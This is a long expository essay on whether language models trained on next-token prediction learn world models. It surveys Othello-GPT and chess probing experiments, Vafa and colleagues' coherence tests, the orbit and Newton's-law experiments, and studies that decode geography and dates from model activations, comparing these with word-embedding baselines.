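The program that generated the synthetic Othello games had no mood, skill or plan. Its choices depended only on which moves were legal, and therefore on the board. This rules out Sutton's easiest reply, that the model has learned to represent a person. He could still say that the sentiment neuron represents a reviewer's mood and that Karvonen's skill vector represents a player. Somebody could insist that Othello-GPT is a model of the program, but a good model of the program has to include the board.

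The Othello experiments therefore refute the general claim that a network trained to predict the next token can learn only about the habits of whoever produced the tokens. But Sutton's critique is about models trained on human text, which differs from game records in relevant ways.

The list of moves fixes the Othello board completely, so the board is strictly a text-implied state. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) loosened this condition by training networks on mixtures of games with different rules. In one variant, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour, so the same moves can lead to a different board, and the network has to infer which game it is reading. It represented the boards of both games in much the same way, and probes fitted to one game could edit its representation of the other game's board almost as well as probes fitted to that other game.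 But the network still only had to infer which of two sets of rules applied, because the moves and the rules together fix the board. The sentence about goldfish, by contrast, doesn't contain enough information to work out how long they remember things.

The game records also contain no false reports about the moves or the board, so these experiments cannot test whether a representation follows the world when speakers are wrong about it. If a club secretary sometimes wrote down the wrong square, a network trained on his records would lower its loss by predicting his errors. It might also track the true position, because later moves would sometimes be impossible on the board he had recorded. None of the Othello or chess experiments described here tested anything like this.

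Another difference is that a move changes the position, whereas a sentence usually only reports a change, as when someone writes that a government has moved its capital. Othello-GPT therefore had to learn how each move affects the board, and Nanda and colleagues could read from its activations which discs the latest move had flipped. This is closer to Sutton's transition model than a map of cities would be. But the probes recovered the present position and the latest change to it, not the position that would follow from a move not yet made. Claim (b) also still applies, because Othello-GPT trained on finished games and never got to make a move and see the reply.

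Finally, the synthetic set covers its subject far more densely than text covers most things. It contains over a billion moves, all on the same 64 squares and under the same rules. In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments, 7.7% to 16.3% of predictions from models not pretrained on language were still illegal after 2 million synthetic games, and these models needed the full set to get below 0.1%. Text about most subjects is probably more like the championship set, which gave Othello-GPT only about 110,000 training games. The network trained on those games usually played legally, and probes recovered the state of about 90% of the squares. But Cao and colleagues point out that it may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board.

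## Is the recovered state a coherent model or a collection of rules of thumb?

The legal moves in Othello depend only on the board and whose turn it is. A network with a coherent model of the game should therefore allow the same continuations after any two openings that lead to the same position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that the championship version of Othello-GPT almost never does this, although probes can recover most of the board from its activations. So a network with a good probe score may have one consistent model or many separate shortcuts.

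### Two tests of coherence

Vafa and colleagues treat a world as a finite set of states, with rules that fix which tokens are legal in each state and which state each token leads to. They say a network has recovered the world if, after any legal history, it can produce exactly the continuations that the current state allows. They prove that a network meets this definition if and only if it always gives some probability to every legal next token and none to any illegal one.

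Nearly perfect predictions of legal moves are much weaker evidence of a coherent model than perfect ones. "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" gives the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which two players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. It would therefore score almost perfectly on a test of single moves, even though it keeps no record of the discs.

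Their two tests therefore use longer continuations. In the compression test, researchers take two histories that end in the same state, let the network continue one, and check whether it also accepts that continuation after the other. A token counts as accepted if the network gives it a probability above 1%. In the distinction test, they take two histories that end in different states and look for continuations that are legal after only one of them. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the network makes. The random Connect Four program would pass the compression test but score zero on recall.

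### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The main experiment used real taxi pick-ups and drop-offs in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. Vafa and colleagues trained one network on each of three kinds of route: shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks. All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of the next turns they predicted were legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

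The new tests gave different results. The last column below shows how often a network still completed a legal sequence when the researchers replaced a random 10% of its moves with other legal ones.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal with 10% of moves replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 10% | 35% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 5% | 37% | 24% | 3% |
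| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 0% | 65% | 27% | 5% |
| Random Othello | 98% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the network trained on random walks, adding a false street only where a route required one. The map had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Occasional errors do not explain this, because when the researchers put errors into true routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

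The map is striking, but it came from the network that coped best with detours. When the researchers replaced half of its turns at random, 97% of its routes were still legal. The network's compression score also depends on a strict rule: a pair of histories fails if the network rejects even one of 30 sampled continuations. It scored 100% when the continuations were a single turn long. Balogh and Jelasity object that the 1% threshold for accepting a token is arbitrary, although Vafa and colleagues also tried other thresholds.

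The Othello results matter more for Sutton's critique. The network trained on random games passes both tests, which considerably strengthens the evidence from the original probes. The network trained on championship games predicts expert moves well enough, but it stops following the rules once the play no longer resembles an expert's. Claim (a), that a language model models speakers and not the world they speak about, fits this network fairly well if players count as speakers.

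The cause may be a shortage of data rather than the use of human games. In Balogh and Jelasity's chess experiments, a network trained on 500,000 expert games made an illegal move in 82% of its games against an opponent playing random legal moves. A network trained on 16 million Lichess games did so in 11%. The two training sets differ in more than size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### The inductive bias probe

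A year later, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposed another approach. It argues that what a network has learned shows in how it generalises from a few examples of a new task. The paper calls its test an inductive bias probe, after the term for a learner's tendency to generalise in one way and not another. Unlike the probes described so far, it does not read activations.

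For Othello, the researchers invent a task by giving every board a label of 0 or 1 at random. They show the network 100 move sequences with the labels of the boards they lead to, and adjust its weights to predict those labels, which is called fine-tuning. They then record the labels it gives to new sequences, and repeat the procedure with 100 invented tasks. If the network generalises by board, two sequences that reach the same board will get the same label every time, and sequences that reach different boards will agree only by chance. The two measures are

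R-IB = P(same label | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same label | different states)

R-IB measures whether the network gives the same label to inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether it gives different labels to inputs in different states. A network that labelled everything 0 would get a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

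Pretraining a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on Othello games did not help it treat identical boards alike, and made it worse at distinguishing different boards. It scored 0.703 on the first measure, R-IB, compared with 0.708 for an untrained copy, and 0.624 on the second, D-IB, compared with 0.843. In the four other types of network that the researchers tested, pretraining raised R-IB but lowered D-IB.

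Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks don't use the board as a basis for new tasks, but another of their experiments suggests they do. They fine-tuned the same networks to predict whether black or white had more discs. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one without pretraining. Pretraining also helped with two other questions about the board.

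This may be partly because the activations contain other information besides the board, such as the order of the moves. With only 100 arbitrary labels, fine-tuning can fit them using any of this information. Counting discs is a more natural task, and a network that already represents each square has most of what it needs to do it. The inductive bias probe is therefore stricter than a test of whether the network uses its board. A network could rely on its board whenever it predicts a move, as the interventions on Othello-GPT indicate, and still fail to generalise according to the board when fine-tuned on an artificial task. The test was also narrow, since all its sequences came from different orderings of the same ten opening moves.

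### Orbits without gravity

The paper's best-known result is about planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler described these as ellipses in the 17th century, which was enough to predict them, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn the force behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of coordinates. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (an R² above 0.9999).

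They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet. In a test on our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test on about 10,000 simulated systems, they ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits the network's answers. The correct formula is Newton's law, which makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of the network's answers. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times when applied to a simple model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

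The network probably doesn't contain five laws matching the five formulas. All the samples came from one fine-tuned network, and if its answers follow no simple law, the search will return whatever formula happens to fit each sample. The experiment does show that the answers did not follow Newton's law.

Another difficulty is that a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is harder to move in the same proportion. The orbits in the training data therefore contain almost no information about the planets' masses, and nobody could work out the force without the mass. This objection doesn't apply to the test on our solar system, because the researchers scaled each planet's forces to remove its mass. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from the motions. The search then gave m₁/eʳ,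 which at least falls with distance but is still wrong.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that the fault lies in the network's design, not in next-step prediction. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the network's token vectors with an R² of only about 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can't be expected to calculate forces from the distances between planets.

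The researchers trained new networks on exact coordinates, with noise added to keep small errors from building up. When a network was given the previous 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with about 0.9. When it was given only the last two, R² rose to 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. The network given 100 positions, which had in effect learned Kepler's model, made better predictions.

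The result for force is less impressive than it looks, because an accurate network that sees only a planet's last two positions has to calculate something very close to the force. If those positions are r₁ and r₂, a straight line at constant speed would take the planet to 2r₂ − r₁. Its actual next position differs from that point by roughly the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time step. Liu and colleagues also kept the sun's mass fixed and relied on linear probes, so they do not show that their network would apply Newton's law to a new task.

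The result for ellipses is a better answer to Vafa and colleagues. They acknowledge that an inductive bias probe can test only for a world model that the researchers have specified. A network might fail a test for Newton's model because it has learned Kepler's, which is also a compact and accurate account of how planets move.

### States that share the same legal moves

If the Othello networks do not generalise by board state, they might generalise by something simpler, which Vafa and colleagues suggest is the set of legal next moves. A smaller world that they also studied shows why.

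Suppose a counter sits on a line of five positions, and each token moves it one step left (L), moves it one step right (R) or leaves it where it is (S). L is illegal at position 1 and R is illegal at position 5, but all three tokens are legal at the middle positions. Each token in the training sequences is drawn at random from the legal ones. At any middle position, the best prediction is a probability of 1/3 for each token, with a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. Knowing which middle position the counter is on would not reduce that loss, because the best prediction depends only on whether the counter is at the left end, at the right end or in between.

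The difference between the middle positions matters later. From position 2, the sequence RRR is legal and ends at position 5. From position 3, RR already reaches position 5, so a third R is illegal. A network that merged positions 2 and 3 and kept only the merged state would start making mistakes at the third R. But a transformer has access to all the earlier tokens at every step, so it can recompute from them whether the counter has reached the end.

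A perfect next-token predictor has to behave correctly after every history, so by the 2024 theorem its behaviour matches the whole world model. At any given step, though, its activations need to contain only the part of the state that affects the next token.

Vafa and colleagues found signs of this kind of merging in all five types of network. In Othello, the transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. When they fine-tuned networks to write out the whole board, the results often contained errors but frequently had the same legal moves as the true board.

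Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that linear probes on their own Othello network did better than chance even on squares that do not affect the next move, though worse than on relevant squares in every layer. The researchers then retrained the network and traced which parts of the training signal had produced each feature. The signal from the next token itself had no detectable effect on the irrelevant squares, but two other sources did. Later predictions draw on activations computed at earlier moves, so errors in the later predictions also shape those activations. And because a transformer applies the same weights at every move, what it learns about a square when the square matters carries over to moves when it doesn't.

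The merging is a matter of degree. In the original Othello-GPT, linear probes recover almost every square, so the network can have dropped only a few. The merged states appear mainly in how networks generalise when researchers fine-tune them.

Random play also makes it unusually easy for a network to merge different boards, because the next move depends only on which moves are legal. In games between people who want to win, players may move differently on two boards with the same legal moves, so a network has to distinguish the boards to predict well. Even then, training at that step rewards the network only for distinguishing boards on which players would move differently.

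### What individual neurons compute

Another way to look for rules of thumb is to examine a network's neurons, the single units that make up its layers. A 2024 analysis of Othello-GPT found a neuron near the input that follows a simple rule. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. This is right when the new disc traps two enemy discs against a friendly one on D4. In other cases it can be wrong, because the rule does not check who owned the discs, and other neurons then have to correct it. Vafa and colleagues cite the 2024 analysis as evidence that the network relies on "bags of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extends that analysis.

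Many rough local rules that work in parallel and correct one another may be close to the best method that Othello-GPT's design allows. A program that replayed a game to find the current board would have to apply up to 60 moves in order, each depending on the result of the one before. Othello-GPT has only eight layers in which to compute the board.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the board with at most four questions on any path. In layer 5, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7). Typically, such a neuron is active when a certain square is empty, the next square on a diagonal holds an enemy disc and the one after that holds a friendly disc.

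This is the rule of Othello applied to one line, not really a rule of thumb. It also takes the state of the board as its input, so finding hundreds of these neurons is not evidence against an internal board. The neuron that reacts to A4, by contrast, helps construct that board and can do so incorrectly.

To test whether the neurons matter, Singh and colleagues switched off those that matched a particular pattern, then looked at positions where that pattern made a move legal. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of these positions, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect is specific to the pattern, but the move kept much of its probability in most positions, so other mechanisms must contribute. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network combines rule-like parts with more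 distributed ones. They also cite Maar's work on circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and do not reduce to such rules.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expected a mixture of coherent model and rules of thumb when they allowed their definition of a world model to hold only approximately, and other findings fit this. Chawla and colleagues trained networks on pairs of games that were identical except that the squares had different tokens. The internal representations of the two games matched after a single rotation, which suggests that they reflect the structure of the game rather than the particular tokens. However, Garg found that Othello-GPT's top prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions overall, but in only 98.67% of those where a player had just missed a turn. A shortcut seems to fail in these positions. The list of moves does not mark missed turns, so a network that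 usually counted moves to work out whose turn it was would get it wrong.

Cao and colleagues looked for the rules themselves in the network. Using linear probes, they could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule an illegal move would break: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a line, or playing out of turn. They have not yet tested whether the network uses this information.

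### Provoking illegal moves in chess

Average accuracy can hide rare failures, so Balogh and Jelasity searched for them. A program played White against each of their chess networks, always making legal moves. In the strongest attack, it chose the move that led the network to give the highest probability to some illegal reply. A network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games against this opponent, compared with 67% against an opponent that moved at random.

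A single illegal reply in a whole game counts as a failure, so these numbers are compatible with a low error rate per move. Most people playing chess without seeing the board would presumably fail too. The experiment proves that the networks' knowledge of the rules is imperfect, but it doesn't show that they have no model of the board.

Another attack chose the moves that would make a probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. If a network picked its replies using the board that the probe reads, this attack should have caused more illegal moves than random play, but it caused fewer (54% compared with 67%). Balogh and Jelasity also trained some networks to report the board as well as predict the next token. For the network trained on 10 million random games, this made no real difference to the strongest attack, which succeeded in 98% of games. Because their probes read only the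 last layer, a board in the middle layers could still have mattered. But the extra training shows that a network can learn to report the board without becoming much better at obeying the rules.

### Do large language models use the maps they build?

Almost all of this evidence comes from fairly small networks trained on a single kind of data, and large language models may behave differently. The two studies led by Vafa include small tests of them. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about how three people were seated when the clues fixed the answer. But its compression score was only 21%, because it often gave inconsistent answers about whether a further statement was possible after two sets of clues with the same meaning. In the 2025 study, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given a planet's path with 10 of its 450 force values and had to fill in the rest, which they mostly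 did badly. But the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the models had to infer which law was relevant as well as apply it. All four models are also well behind current ones.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) report a more informative experiment in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They place fruit names on a grid, for example four by four, and give a language model a list of the names visited on a random walk across it. No training text describes this grid, so the model has to infer the layout from the list. A linear probe can then recover from the activations which fruits are next to each other. The prompt then gives a few pairs of fruits that are two steps apart in one direction, and the model has to continue the pattern for a new fruit. Lepori and colleagues had earlier found that both open and commercial models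 fail at this task, even when they have represented the grid.

Matsutani and colleagues added worked examples from other grids, with the fruits in different places, which improved the predictions of nine models from seven families. In the Qwen3 models they examined most closely, the probe recovered the layout about equally well with and without the examples, so the examples had not given the models a better map. To see whether the models used the map, the researchers removed the part of the activations that encoded it and compared the damage with the effect of removing an unrelated part of the same size. The map made more difference to the predictions when the examples were present.

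In this case, the probe alone would have suggested that the models had a working map, and the task alone that they had none. The same caution applies to the inductive bias probe, because a network that fails to generalise by state after fine-tuning on 100 examples may still contain the state in a form it could use with other training or prompting.

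## Do the maps and timelines inside language models reflect the Earth or word use?

The fruit grids in the last experiment existed only in the prompt. Language models also learn about real places during pretraining, so researchers can compare the locations they decode from a model with an atlas. In the best-known attempt, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", through Meta's Llama-2 models and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from these activations, then tested it on new names. Five more datasets covered places in the United States, places in New York City, the death years of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the dates of newspaper headlines.

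For the largest model, R² (the share of the variation the probe predicted) was 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.84 for death years, but only 0.36 for New York. Nonlinear probes did little better.

Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a probe might score well even if the model had no map. Suppose a model has a yes-or-no feature for each country and no information about where any country lies. A probe could multiply the feature for France by France's latitude, do the same for every other country, and add up the results. The probe would place both Lille and Marseille in the middle of France, but its score would still be high. The geography would come from the labels that the researchers used to fit the probe.

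Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes without any places from one country, then applied them to that country. Their error measure was the share of other places whose predicted position was closer to the true location than the place's own predicted position. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put an unseen country in the right direction but at the wrong point. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned about location, because features for larger regions could produce the same pattern. When a whole New York borough was left out, the error was 0.433, close to random guessing. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

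"Language Models Represent Space and Time" concludes that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model". It accepts that a map and a timeline are not a causal model of how the world changes. The paper contrasts its conclusion with the view that language models learn only a huge collection of superficial statistics, but it does not test how well such statistics would do on its data.

### How much do word statistics recover?

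Earlier work suggested that static word embeddings would predict locations fairly well. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) recounts that Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities from word co-occurrences in 2009. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues found that three early language models predicted city coordinates no better than Word2Vec, a method for making static word embeddings.

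Barenholtz ran the missing comparison by testing three standard sets of static embeddings on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures. These embeddings give each word one fixed vector, and the vector for "St. Peter's Basilica" is the average of its words' vectors, so no network processes the name. Linear probes on these averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for the Llama-2 models. For year of death, they reached 0.42 to 0.57, compared with 0.79 to 0.84.

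An average of word vectors can't distinguish two places with the same name. Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec to see how much this mattered. It gives every Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, computed from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The table covers the places and people that have such a vector.

| Representation | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Places: median error | Year of death: R² | Year of death: median error |
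|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, average of words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B (language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B (language model) | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Barenholtz describes the article vectors as matching Pythia on places, which is true of R², but Pythia's typical error is less than half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so Pythia must usually be closer but sometimes very wrong. Barenholtz acknowledges that the article vectors also have an advantage, because each one is already tied to the right Washington, for example, while a language model has to infer which Washington is meant from the name.

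Most of Llama-2's remaining advantage over averaged word vectors comes from sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. Barenholtz calculated that guessing the average position of each place's country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the language models scored. Gurnee and Tegmark's worry about countries was therefore justified, because a model could score 0.91 without having a map.

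A map should also order places within a country. Within countries, Llama-2-7B's predictions correlated with the true positions at only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, though these figures were well above GloVe's 0.06 and 0.05. The timeline was worse, with a correlation of 0.12 within centuries.

But the low figures for places are partly due to the probe. Differences within countries make up only 3% or 4% of the variation in the coordinates, so getting them right barely improves the fit of a probe trained on the whole globe. Barenholtz also removed from the activations everything that a place's country could predict, and fitted a new probe to what was left. Llama-2's correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what GloVe could predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. This seems to be the paper's strongest evidence for a finer map inside Llama-2, and a linear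 function of GloVe's vectors can't account for most of it. The article vectors might account for more, since they order places within countries better than GloVe does.

### Why word counts produce circles and sheets

If simple word counts contain this much geography, there should be a mathematical reason. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer one. They start from a measure of how strongly two words are associated,

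log [P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))],

where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur near each other and P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of each word separately. The score is zero if the words meet as often as chance predicts, positive if they meet more often and negative if they meet less often. Static embedding models in effect choose vectors whose dot products reproduce these scores.

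A simplified example with the four seasons shows what follows. Suppose a season's score is 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season. These vectors reproduce every score exactly:

spring (1, 0), summer (0, 1), autumn (−1, 0), winter (0, −1)

The dot product of spring and summer, for instance, is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, and that of spring and autumn is −1. The four points lie on a circle in the order of the year, although the only input was a table of scores.

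The table gives a circle because each score depends only on how far apart two seasons are. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and found that months in real text approximately follow it. They prove that when it holds, the components of the word vectors are sine and cosine waves, with the slowest waves contributing most. The repeating months give a closed loop, historical years give an open curve, and places on a map give a curved sheet. A linear probe can recover a date or a latitude by adding up enough of the waves. For the 48 contiguous American states, a model that used only the distances between the states' centres produced patterns similar to those in word embeddings and in a language model's activations.

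Embeddings can arrange the months in a circle without any data on how often the months occur together. When Karkada and colleagues deleted those counts from their Wikipedia statistics, the months still came out in the right order (the researchers left out May, which has other meanings). The order comes from the months' associations with other seasonal words. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" the other way round. A control with the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not recover the order. In the mathematical version of this account, words become associated because a hidden variable, the time of year, affects how likely each one is.

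The proofs cover static embeddings. Large language models show similar shapes, but they also adjust to context, which Karkada and colleagues do not claim to explain. Their theory does show that a method that only counts neighbouring words will arrange months in a circle and cities in a sheet. This undermines the popular inference that a system with these shapes has grasped how time or space is laid out.

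### Unseen continents and unseen dates

Barenholtz also repeated the test holding out whole continents. For every representation, including Llama-2's, the probe's predictions for a continent missing from its training data were worse than guessing the average position, which makes R² negative. Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. For the Americas, its median error in longitude was 152 degrees, out of a maximum of 180.

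The theory of Karkada and colleagues suggests a more ordinary explanation for this result, which looks like strong evidence against a map. Suppose a network stored longitude perfectly, as a position on a circle, using the sine and cosine of the angle. A probe fitted only to places within 45 degrees of Greenwich could do well by multiplying the sine by 60, which gives 30 degrees for a place at 30 and about 42 for a place at 45. Tokyo lies at about 140 degrees east, where the sine is 0.64, so the probe would put it at about 39 degrees, near the longitude of Moscow. That is an error of about 100 degrees, even though the network's map is perfect. A fairer test might check whether the distances between places on the unseen continent are correct.

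The language models did better than the baselines on dates. When Barenholtz left whole periods of history out of the probe's training data, Llama-2 and Pythia still had positive scores (0.19 and 0.11), while all the static embeddings tested, including the article vectors, had negative scores. But the language models' errors were large. Llama-2's median error was 509 years for people who died before 1150 when the training data excluded that period.

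Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found a similar limit without fitting a probe. They used the vectors that commercial embedding models output for a whole text. They subtracted the vectors of a few early texts from those of a few late ones to get a direction, then ranked other texts by how far they lay along it. On American State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, with three early and three late speeches defining the direction, one model's ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.79 with the true order (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Using only Republican presidents' speeches raised τ to 0.87.

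The same method could order days of newspaper coverage between 2020 and 2025 that fell between the days used to define the direction, but it could not reliably order days before or after them. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects how the news changed over that period rather than a general axis of time. They list shifts in topic, jargon and grammar as possible explanations. The signal remained when they masked years, events and people's names, though they call those results preliminary.

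Their tests on places were similarly ambiguous. Ranking landmarks by longitude gave a τ of 0.80, but the Statue of Liberty ended up far from New York. Feuerstein and colleagues suggest that this is because replicas stand in many countries, or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words. Either way, the vector seems to reflect how people use the name.

### Do models use location when they answer?

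The evidence so far concerns what researchers can read from a model's activations, and a static baseline can't settle whether the model uses that information. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *More than Correlation*. They gave GPT-Neo, a small language model, prompts such as "Paris is located in the country of" and used a probe to adjust the activations for the city's name. Moving the probe's reading closer to the city's true coordinates raised next-word accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points. Moving it away from them reduced accuracy almost to zero.

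Chen and colleagues take this as proof that the model uses its map. However, repeatedly changing the activations to increase the probe's error can move them far from anything the network normally produces, and many kinds of damage would then stop it from naming a country. For this prompt, they report no comparison with a random change of the same size. In a more specific experiment, they changed Tokyo's activations so that the probe gave the coordinates of Buenos Aires, then passed the result to a classifier trained to name the country. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change the answer. By contrast, the edits to Othello-GPT's internal board changed the network's predicted moves almost exactly as the rules required.

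Gurnee and Tegmark also had some causal evidence. They found single neurons whose activity followed the location or date of a name. When they set the value of one time neuron, Llama-2's prediction of the decade of a famous song, film or book changed. Switching off one space neuron did the most harm to predictions of the word "Europe". When they switched off another, the most affected passages were mostly descriptions of climate, where the next token was often part of a climate code, such as the one for tropical savanna. The model could be using a place's location to infer its climate, but the neuron could equally represent a warm climate and seem to follow location because warm places lie near the equator.

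Larger edits are possible in newer models. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found directions in Llama 2's activations that shift its answers. When asked when the philosopher Karl Popper was born, the model normally gives the correct year, 1902. As they moved the activations along a birth-year direction, the answer changed to 1929, then 1957, then 1968. The average rank correlation between the size of the edit and the model's answer was 0.84 for birth year but only 0.55 for longitude.

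These directions were not very specific. In the 13-billion-weight model, the average correlation was 0.85 for the property that Heinzerling and Inui meant to change and 0.58 for others, so an edit to a birth year might also change a population. Some of the directions may partly represent "a larger number". Heinzerling and Inui also fitted the directions to the model's answers rather than the true values, so a direction controls the model's answer about Popper's birth, whether or not that answer is right.

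The clearest causal evidence comes from questions about the calendar. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 questions such as "What is four months after January?" and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The averages for days and months formed loops. The researchers then replaced the model's activations with points between one answer's average and another's. When the points followed the loop, the model's answer moved through the days in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When they followed a straight line across the loop, the answer jumped between days that are not neighbours, and the model sometimes favoured unrelated words. The shape therefore affects what the model does, even though word counts can explain where such a shape comes from. But the activations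 came from a late layer, where they may already reflect the coming answer, and the questions were about the calendar, not places.

The evidence that models use their spatial representations is weaker. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) examined spatial reasoning problems and found that swapping activations in the middle layers reliably shifted the answers, but it describes the spatial information as fragmented and "weakly integrated into decision-making". In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three recent open models the coordinates of Airbnb properties in Los Angeles and London and asked for descriptions of the locations. Without extra training, two of the models scored lower than a baseline that picked a real description at random, and the third scored slightly higher. The scores measured similarity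 of wording, which favoured the baseline because even a randomly chosen description is worded like a listing. Still, the results fit Gurnee and Tegmark's poor results for New York, and models may have usable spatial information at the scale of continents but not at the scale of streets.

### Word use that depends on the Earth

Barenholtz argues that if fixed word associations support the same decoding, then decoding alone can't show that a model has built a map, but explicitly does not claim that language models lack one. The argument also doesn't show that the decoded information is only about words, because geography is one of the reasons the words occur together. Neighbouring towns share weather, crops, rivers and roads, so people who write about them mention the same things. Heinzerling and Inui likewise trace such patterns in language to the locality of physical reality.

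In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) gave 5,075 real cities meaningless codes and trained small networks on text without any of the usual vocabulary. Lines such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769" stated the distance between two cities, and other tasks concerned angles, areas and whether two lines cross. The training text contained no coordinates, but linear probes could recover the cities' positions from most of the networks. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the outline of the world map was visible even without a probe. The networks learned only from the statistics of text, and the cities' positions had determined every number in that text.

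The resulting map was less unified than it looked. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained the seven-task network further on one task, using examples that included them. If all the tasks relied on a single map, the network should have been able to learn a city's location through one task and use it in the others. It could do this to a considerable extent when the new examples were about angles, but when they were about distances, it could use the new cities only for distances.

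Ordinary text is also a much less direct record of geography than Park's. Barenholtz looked for the words whose vectors were most similar to those of place names in each direction. Southern places were closer to "dengue", a disease of warm climates. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "learnt", and western ones to the names of American universities. The link with dengue depends on where the mosquitoes live, and would exist whoever wrote the text. The link with spelling depends on who writes in English about which places. Both help a probe predict coordinates, and we can't tell from a good score how much each contributes. Links between words and seasons are mixed in the same way. "Ski" goes with December mainly because so many writers of English describe the northern hemisphere.

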